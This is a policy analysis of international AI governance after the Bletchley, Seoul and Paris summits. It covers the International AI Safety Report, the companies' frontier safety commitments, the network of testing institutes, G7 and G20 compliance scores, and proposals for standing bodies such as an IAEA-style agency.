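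The British government commissioned the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report and does most of the organising. The secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, and a second team works at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. More than 100 experts contributed, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that governments nominate an advisory panel but the experts had full discretion over the content.

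That arrangement gives the report independent authors, as the IPCC has, but governments do not approve its findings. The experts do not advise governments on particular policies (*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, on the law firm blog Inside Privacy), but they do recommend that developers combine several kinds of protection, including tests for dangerous capabilities and incident reports (IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*).

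Support for Bengio's report has narrowed slightly. Thirty countries nominated panel members for the first edition and 29 for the second, which the United States did not back. The report also has a parallel at the United Nations, where the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has issued its *Preliminary Report*. The UN panel has a mandate from the whole membership, while Bengio's report depends heavily on one government's budget. But Britain has paid for it under two parties and through four summits, longer than most G7 or G20 initiatives on AI have kept their sponsor.

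### What companies promised at Seoul

Before Bletchley, Britain had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies. At Seoul, Britain and South Korea turned that request into the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, and four more joined later. The signatories came from more countries than the G7 process had reached, and included Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China.

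Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, covering four steps:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before and during training and before release.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it.
3. Explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Stop developing or deploying a model if it could not do so.

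The last step matters most because the Hiroshima code has no equivalent. The Seoul signatories accepted that some risks should stop a release, although each company sets its own threshold.

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by late 2025, according to METR, the laboratory that has tested models for OpenAI. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, met the deadline only in the last days before the Paris summit. Mistral and the three Chinese signatories were not on the list.

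Twelve out of 20 is a good rate for a voluntary promise, and the twelve include most of the strongest Western developers. But publishing a framework is easier than following it. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for retreating from its pause commitments, a promise that the Seoul text had made central. The Seoul commitments have no secretariat or budget, and the Paris signatories only took note of them, so they do not require a company that weakens its framework to explain itself to any government.

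Lawmakers have since adopted part of the idea. California now requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for something similar. These rules apply to companies that sell into those markets, including some that did not attend the Seoul summit.

### The network of institutes

The third lasting product is a group of government testing bodies. Britain set up the first AI safety institute in 2023, and other governments followed. In Seoul, several of them signed a statement of intent on cooperation, and in November 2024 they launched a network in San Francisco. Its ten members at the time were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They planned to cooperate on research,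 common testing methods and guidance on interpreting results, and to help countries without such expertise.

Two members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from their names before the network did. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*, and the American institute dropped the word a few months later. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without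 'safety'* (2025).

The new name describes the work. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members presented their first joint guidance, which is for outside organisations that test AI models. It explains how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A careless tester can conclude that a model is harmless when a better prompt would have revealed a dangerous ability. Canada's institute argued separately that testers should be open about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon. The members want to cover AI agents next.

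All ten members have stayed, including the United States. Each government pays for its own institute, and neither the launch statement nor the later announcements mention a joint budget. The members share a method but have no joint right to examine models, a distinction that became important in September 2026.

That month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. An unnamed American official justified the request by saying that the companies were American. The United States was thus keeping models from Britain, which coordinates the network to which both belong. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a newspaper report cited by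 Rozen (2026), in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Access for British testers had been one of the main practical results of Bletchley, but it was always voluntary, and a request from the American government was enough to interrupt it.

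### How the series compares on persistence

| Test | AI summits | G7 | G20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later texts repeat it | Frontier risk disappears from the main text by 2026 | Hosts still cite the Hiroshima code | Hosts still cite the 2019 principles, more weakly in 2026 |
| An organisation runs it | British institute, Mila and the national institutes | OECD | None of its own |
| Someone pays | Mostly the British government, plus each institute's government | OECD members | Little beyond each host's year |
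| Conduct changes | 12 of 20 companies published frameworks, and developers opened models to testers | 44 organisations answered a questionnaire | Governments wrote strategies, perhaps regardless |

The summits did worst at preserving agreed language, since the hosts in Paris and New Delhi dropped Bletchley's, and best at producing practical results. The initiatives from Bletchley and Seoul have staff, money and at least some effect on what developers do. The frameworks are the clearest example, because each company had to write down the conditions under which it would stop. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such policies before the Seoul summit, so the commitments cannot explain theirs. The commitments better explain the policies of companies that hurried to finish in February 2025.

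The projects have lasted in large part because Britain never handed them over to the next host. It kept the report's secretariat in its own institute and took on coordinating the network. If a British government closed that institute, the report would lose its main secretariat and the network would lose its coordinator at the same time. The Hiroshima reporting framework is safer in this respect, because the OECD would keep running it without Japanese officials.

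### Did the broader themes drive out the original purpose?

The summit texts readily support the argument that rotating hosts drew attention away from frontier risk. In little more than two years, governments went from warning of catastrophic harm to issuing a declaration that did not contain the word "risk". The Paris statement omitted the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. By November 2026, governments that wanted to write about loss of control and shutdown did so in the Paris Call, outside the summit series and with only nine countries. Covering farming, skills and energy also leaves ministers less time for frontier risk, the one subject that other forums were neglecting.

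The defence of the broader themes is that a narrow meeting of rich countries would have lost most of its audience, because governments with few AI companies had little reason to keep attending a summit about the safety of other countries' models. These themes brought in some 60 more countries than Bletchley, many of them African and Asian states that G7 texts only invite to join. They also kept most of the original group together. Of the 29 parties at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

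Broader themes do not attract support as reliably as this defence assumes. The United States and Britain declined to sign the broad Paris statement, while both the United States and China signed Bletchley's narrower warning about catastrophic harm. The texts that drew the fewest objections asked very little of governments. China did not join the ministerial statement at Seoul, where ministers began to discuss thresholds.

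The change of US administration in January 2025 probably mattered more than any host's choice of theme. The Biden administration had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, but the Trump administration rejected the Paris text within a month of taking office. If India had put the Bletchley warning into its draft, it might well have lost the American endorsement. India could still have kept its widely endorsed declaration and offered the warning as a separate text for those who wanted it. South Korea and Britain had used separate texts in 2024, when leaders and ministers adopted different documents.

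### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The published plans bring back the word "safe" but apply it to how people use AI, and they do not mention frontier models or severe risk. The Swiss have deliberately left the agenda open to new developments.

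Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is leading preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit. Her experience may suit the task, because CERN is a rare scientific institution that governments have jointly paid for and run for decades. The Swiss government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It wants the summit to produce lasting partnerships and initiatives. When it first decided to seek the role of host, it also hoped to highlight international law and fundamental rights, the Council said.

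The gap between summits has grown each time, from six months after Bletchley to 16 months before Geneva, while developers have released models faster. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also announced at the United Nations in September 2026 that Britain plans to raise AI standards in the G20 in 2027, which would take the subject to one of the forums that Sunak had bypassed.

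## Can a forum that changes host every year coordinate on frontier risk?

Two research groups at the University of Toronto track whether G7 and G20 members keep their summit promises. Members usually keep their promises on AI, and the AI commitments the groups have tested since 2018 scored between 73% and 100%. But none of those commitments required a government to do anything about the dangers of frontier models, so the high scores don't show that members are coordinating on frontier risk.

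### How the Toronto groups score a promise

John Kirton directs both groups, and volunteers do the research. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, describe the method:

1. Analysts count the commitments in the summit texts, meaning specific, public promises of future action. Rio had 174.
2. They select a small number to test, 13 for Rio. The selection should reflect the agenda and the host's priorities, and governments must be able to act on each promise within a year.
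3. They search public sources for what each member did before the next summit.
4. They give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise.
5. They average these marks and convert the average S into a percentage with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1).

The conversion is generous, because a promise that every member only partly kept would average 0 and score 50%. At Kananaskis in 2025, G7 leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI. Six of the eight members earned +1, while Japan and the United States earned 0. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the resulting average of 0.75 as 88%.

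| Summit | What members had promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote retraining for workers | 75% |
| G7 Biarritz, 2019 | Explore ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| G7 Cornwall, 2021 | Rally partners around a human-centric approach to AI, building on GPAI | 94% |
| G20 Rome, 2021 | Advance the G20 AI Principles, with small firms in mind | 73% |
| G7 Hiroshima, 2023 | Set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |
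| G20 New Delhi, 2023 | Promote cooperation and further discussions on governing AI | 100% |
| G7 Apulia, 2024 | Make AI support equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| G20 Rio, 2024 | Work with digital platforms on transparency | 79% |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Invest in AI adoption by small firms | 88% |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Use AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

The G7 scores up to 2023 come from *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025), and each covers a single commitment. Leaders made only one AI commitment in 2019 and one in 2021. In 2018 they made 24, from which the analysts chose one on retraining. They did not score the commitments on safety research or guidance on human intervention in AI decisions. The 94% score for Apulia, from the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar 2025), also covers only one of about 25 AI commitments.

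The figures vary more for digital policy as a whole. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* reports 75% for 2018, 72% for 2019, 97% for 2023 and 94% for 2024. It also gives an average of 74% over 22 commitments, which is hard to reconcile with 72% as the worst year. Kirton used the same 74% in June 2026 to describe the G7's record on AI and quantum technology, although six months earlier he had put the average for AI alone at 92%. Kirton (2026) gives the G20 an average of 75% on digital policy over 19 assessments, compared with 71% for all subjects, in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*.

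### What the scores leave out

The G20's two AI scores differ mainly because the tests differed. For the Rome promise, the *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) required "strong actions", such as new money or legislation, under all five recommendations to governments, and some of those actions had to help small firms. Ten members passed, nine passed in part and South Africa failed. Germany, Canada and South Korea scored below Argentina.

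Two years later, G20 members promised to cooperate and keep talking. Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, gave full marks to all 20 members, including China and Russia. Their guidelines let a verbal affirmation count as an action, and their evidence for Argentina starts with a seminar on web accessibility and AI. The rise from 73% to 100% shows that the second promise was easier to keep. Neither assessment covered the section of the G20 AI Principles on what developers should do, which is where safety appears.

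The analysts also count any relevant action after a summit, whether or not the summit caused it. The Hiroshima score is an exception, because the leaders asked ministers for a working group that would not otherwise have existed. But the promise was only to hold discussions by the end of the year, so the ministers could have kept it without writing a code of conduct.

The scores are more useful for comparing members under the same test, or for following one member over time. Rudolph and MacKellar report that the United States had scored 95% on its promises from Apulia by December 2024. By May 2025, four months after President Trump took office, its score was 75%. No other member's score fell.

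### Attention and effect

Digital issues made up 47% of the commitments at Kananaskis and a smaller share at Évian a year later, as Bitter observes. At Kananaskis they accounted for 70 of 148 commitments, including 22 on quantum technology. Kirton (2026) counts 172 commitments at Évian in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*. Ten of these, about 6%, concern children's safety online, and he finds none on AI in general.

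These counts are only a rough measure of attention, because the analysts split sentences into parts. The Charlevoix vision of 2018 has 12 numbered commitments, which they count as 23. They count a single promise to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalised people in AI as three commitments.

The share of commitments is a poor guide to work on frontier risk. Kirton found that only eight of the 47 commitments in the Kananaskis statement on AI recognised any risk, even counting phrases such as respect for personal data. Évian produced fewer digital commitments and far less text on AI, but it did more about frontier risk, though not much. Leaders there asked for more information sharing about frontier models, and in October finance ministers approved exercises on AI-assisted attacks.

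The G20's record is similar. By Kirton's count, its leaders made 48 digital commitments at Hangzhou in 2016 and six at Osaka in 2019, yet later hosts kept citing the AI principles the leaders welcomed at Osaka.

People in the same research group can interpret the same summit differently. The day after the Évian summit, *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave it a B for the goal of strengthening cooperation on AI risk assessment. The paper based the grade on the leaders' request that finance ministers discuss AI, which Kirton did not count as a commitment on AI. The grade reflects the request's wording, since nobody had yet had time to act on it.

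### What coordination would require

Suppose a developer discovers that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, or that someone has stolen the model's weights. Governments in other countries would need to hear about it quickly and trust the test results. They would also need to have agreed beforehand what to do, and have a way to confirm that the developer had done it.

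Shared evaluations require common methods and access to the models. A host can help with methods, as France did in May 2026, when digital ministers agreed to start discussing how to make risk assessments comparable. The network of government testing institutes was already working on the problem. Access is harder for a host to secure because developers and the US government control it. An American promise not to keep allied testers away from new models would help more than another paper on methods, but a British or French host can only ask for that promise.

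Governments can warn each other quickly only if each has someone on duty and all agree on what to report. Kirton notes that G7 leaders held a virtual summit on 11 March 2026, 11 days after the United States attacked Iran. That is fast for heads of government but far too slow for a theft of model weights, which can be copied in hours. In the late 1990s the G8 dealt with a similar problem by creating a network of police contacts, available day and night, who could ask one another to preserve electronic evidence. The network outlasted many changes of host and spread well beyond the G8. A host could propose the same arrangement for AI incidents, and it would cost little.

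Agreed thresholds would link a test result to an action, such as withholding a model from release. Summits can agree on numbers when members want them. At Évian, the leaders set a goal of cutting their dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths and permanent magnets to below 60% by 2030. An AI threshold would be harder because it would need revision as models and tests changed, and because it would restrict a few mostly American companies. The minerals target doesn't restrict any of the members' leading firms in this way. Ministers at Seoul promised in 2024 to work on AI thresholds, but the next host dropped the subject. Whoever takes it up again would have to assign the work to people who stay in post longer than a year.

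Verification is the weakest part of the G7's and G20's work on AI. The OECD publishes companies' reports without verifying them, and the Toronto volunteers work from public sources. But the G7 has created a body that does check compliance in another field, the Financial Action Task Force, which its leaders founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force, whose secretariat is housed at the OECD, has its members examine one another's laws and enforcement. It also publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, which makes banks more cautious about dealing with them. An equivalent for AI could examine how well each government supervises its developers, but its examiners would need to see confidential information about models.

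A yearly host can therefore start all of this work, but others have to run it. The changing chair is also not the only obstacle. At Évian, with Trump present, the leaders created three official-level arrangements, two to fight drug trafficking through ports and one for cooperation on critical minerals, but nothing similar for AI. The minerals platform is meant to share information on stockpiles and run emergency exercises, which is close to what frontier AI would need.

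### The case for the clubs

Kirton thinks AI governance at the highest level depends on the G7. He points out that the leader of every member country has attended every annual summit since 1975, whereas six leaders, including those of the United States, China and Russia, missed the G20 in Johannesburg. A small group whose leaders all attend can also react to events. Ebola was not on the agenda for the Évian summit when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 17 May 2026, but a month later the leaders agreed on 11 commitments about it.

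On this view, the OECD provides the continuity that the clubs lack. The Global Solutions Initiative's *G20 Performance on the Digital Economy* (2019) advised the G20 to name the OECD in its digital commitments and hold regular meetings of digital ministers. It noted 95% compliance among members after the 2017 Hamburg summit, which followed such a meeting. The Hiroshima process is better evidence, since leaders requested it in May 2023, it had produced a code by October, and the OECD then built and revised a reporting framework under three other presidencies.

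The compliance data add little support for the idea that G20 members comply more when a partner organisation covers the subject. Kirton found that compliance was 74% on subjects with an obvious partner, such as the Financial Stability Board for financial regulation, and 71% overall. It was 75% on digital policy, for which he found no partner organisation in the G20's own review of its work.

Kirton's figures also support the main objection, which is that attention to AI depended on a Canadian host. G7 leaders made 24 AI commitments at Charlevoix in 2018, then only two in the next four years, with none in 2020 or 2022. His defenders can answer that little was lost, because in those years the OECD adopted its principles, opened its policy observatory and set up a permanent working party.

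That answer is convincing for work that moves slowly, such as comparing laws or collecting companies' reports. It is less convincing for an emergency, because the OECD has no power over a model's release and no system for alerting governments at night. Supporters of the G7 have asked for more. Scott wanted the leaders at Évian to mandate interoperable reporting on high-risk AI, but they did not.

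### Dependence on the host and on Washington

Kirton (2026) quotes the American political scientist Ian Bremmer's description of a "G zero world", in which the United States pulls back and no other country or group can replace it. According to Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, governance of the leading models was "mostly absent" from the discussions at Kananaskis, although the G7 had pioneered the Hiroshima code two years earlier.

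*Évian 2026* (2026), from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, is more positive about the French summit, which it describes as an experiment in working with companies and middle powers. But it concedes that the session with AI executives created "no formal institutional arrangements" and that inviting selected outsiders into a small group raises questions of legitimacy. It also warns that summits may only endorse deals governments have made elsewhere. The trusted-partner idea, for example, depended on talks with the US commerce secretary.

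American compliance gives this view some support. It fell after Apulia, and the United States had the lowest score of the 21 members assessed on the Rio commitments, at 27%. It did much better on the digital promises from Kananaskis, which suited its plans. Judging by these scores, Washington seems to keep the commitments it would have chosen for itself, and so far it has not chosen any on frontier risk.

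Bitter thinks the G7 has become the main forum where rich governments meet the most powerful AI companies, but that excluding China undermines any claim to speak for the world. China's absence is also a practical problem, because Chinese developers publish some of the best open-weight models and a threshold that applied only to their competitors would leave a large gap.

One objection to replacing the summits with a permanent body is that most of the leading developers would still be American, and the US government could refuse to join as easily as it ignores a summit text. Including China would not guarantee progress either. The G20 includes both the US and China, and it has agreed on AI only when the text required very little.

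Critics of the clubs can reply that a host may talk to China about a narrow problem without admitting it to the group. Macron did this for economic imbalances in 2026. China took part in a virtual summit he convened on 11 June, four days before Évian, and the G7 leaders welcomed the meeting in their statement. He and President Xi had also agreed in Beijing in December 2025 to cooperate on AI. Presidents Biden and Xi set another precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A warning system for stolen weights or escaped models would be similarly narrow, and neither government would have to reveal how its best models work.

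### Proposals for standing bodies

Many people who accept that diagnosis want institutions that do not depend on a host. The United Nations has gone furthest toward creating them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence without recommending policies. Governments and others will compare approaches at the Dialogue, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both the panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military uses of AI.

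António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, pressed for both bodies. He argues mainly that they would include more countries, since most belong to neither the G7 nor the G20 and have little say in how AI develops. China is also a UN member, so the panel's findings are harder to dismiss as one bloc's opinion.

American opposition is the main weakness. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel can publish without Washington's approval, which partly offsets this weakness. But it has no right to test models or see companies' records, and the Dialogue takes no binding decisions. Together they can provide a common account of the risks, but other bodies would have to supply the warnings, thresholds and checks.

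In a 2020 policy brief, Thorsten Jelinek, Wendell Wallach and Danil Kerimi proposed a G20 coordinating committee for the governance of AI. It would plan and coordinate the work that many existing organisations already do on AI risks. The G20 has a stronger claim to this role than the G7 because it includes both the United States and China, and because heads of government can commit their ministries.

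A committee of this sort could vanish when the chair changes, as South Africa's AI task force did in 2026. The proposal's supporters could point to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up in London in April 2009 and which has its own secretariat in Basel. It was not founded by treaty and cannot compel anyone, yet it has kept working through every presidency since, and in 2026 it warned G20 finance ministers about AI-driven cyber risk. That precedent is encouraging, but the leaders of 2009 were in the middle of a financial crisis and already had regulators who understood banks. Few governments have comparable expertise in frontier AI, and most have not yet felt the same urgency.

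Some want an agency with inspectors. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that efforts to build superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), able to inspect systems and require audits. Robert Trager and colleagues worked out a different design that year in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. It would work roughly like this:

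1. Member states agree on standards for overseeing AI developers.
2. The organisation examines whether each country's regulators apply them.
3. Members refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from countries without a certificate.
4. They can also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

The advantage of this scheme is that a government with weak oversight would lose trade, whereas a government gains little from following the Hiroshima code. The design borrows from several bodies, including the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created, so a treaty agency of this kind is closer to the G7's own history than it may sound.

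One objection to an IAEA-style agency for AI is that it would take too long to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953 and the IAEA began work in 1957, whereas AI developers now release new models every few months. Another objection is that compliance would be hard to verify, since a stolen model fits on a few disks and inspectors cannot weigh it like uranium. Supporters reply that training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from few manufacturers and are much easier to count. The agency can also start with a few willing countries.

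Getting American consent is the harder problem. A group without the United States would have to impose trade barriers on the country that makes most of the leading models, and Canada and the Europeans showed in June 2026 how badly they wanted access to those models. If the United States joined on its own terms, the group would look more like the American-led coalition that AI executives proposed at Évian, and the other members would have little power to check the United States.

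A body modelled on the Financial Stability Board seems the most realistic of the three proposals. It could begin with warnings and common tests, would need no treaty, and would leave enforcement to national regulators. But a summit host would still have to propose it, and the United States would have to allow it.

### The hosts of 2027

The United States takes over the G7 in 2027. Kirton predicted in December 2025 that technology, centred on AI, and energy would be central to the American summit, but his forecast is not the summit's programme. Washington will inherit the finance ministers' exercises and the idea of a high-level expert group on frontier AI, which the French chair's October statement left open. As host, it can let either lapse without anyone else's approval.

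The US administration may have reasons to keep the exercises. Kirton argues that Anthropic's Mythos model convinced the US government that it needs some AI regulation and allied help with cybersecurity. The administration reviews some models before release, so it has accepted part of the case for testing. It might use its G7 year to seek allied support for American tests and access rules, which would bring more coordination on cyberattacks without giving the other members much influence.

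Britain will hold the G20 presidency, where Prime Minister Burnham's government wants to raise AI standards. The best opening may be a line in the statement that ministers adopted at Chapel Hill in September 2026, which encourages members to "advance measurement science for AI". Britain could propose joint work on testing methods to act on that line, which Washington and Beijing have already accepted. This would be a modest start and would not require any company to submit a model for testing.

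Britain is better placed than most hosts to continue the work it starts. It already coordinates the network of testing institutes and pays for most of the International AI Safety Report. If the G7 keeps to its usual order, Britain will also chair it in 2028, so it could take the same proposal to both groups in consecutive years. South Korea, the G20 host for 2028, co-hosted the Seoul summit, where companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk.
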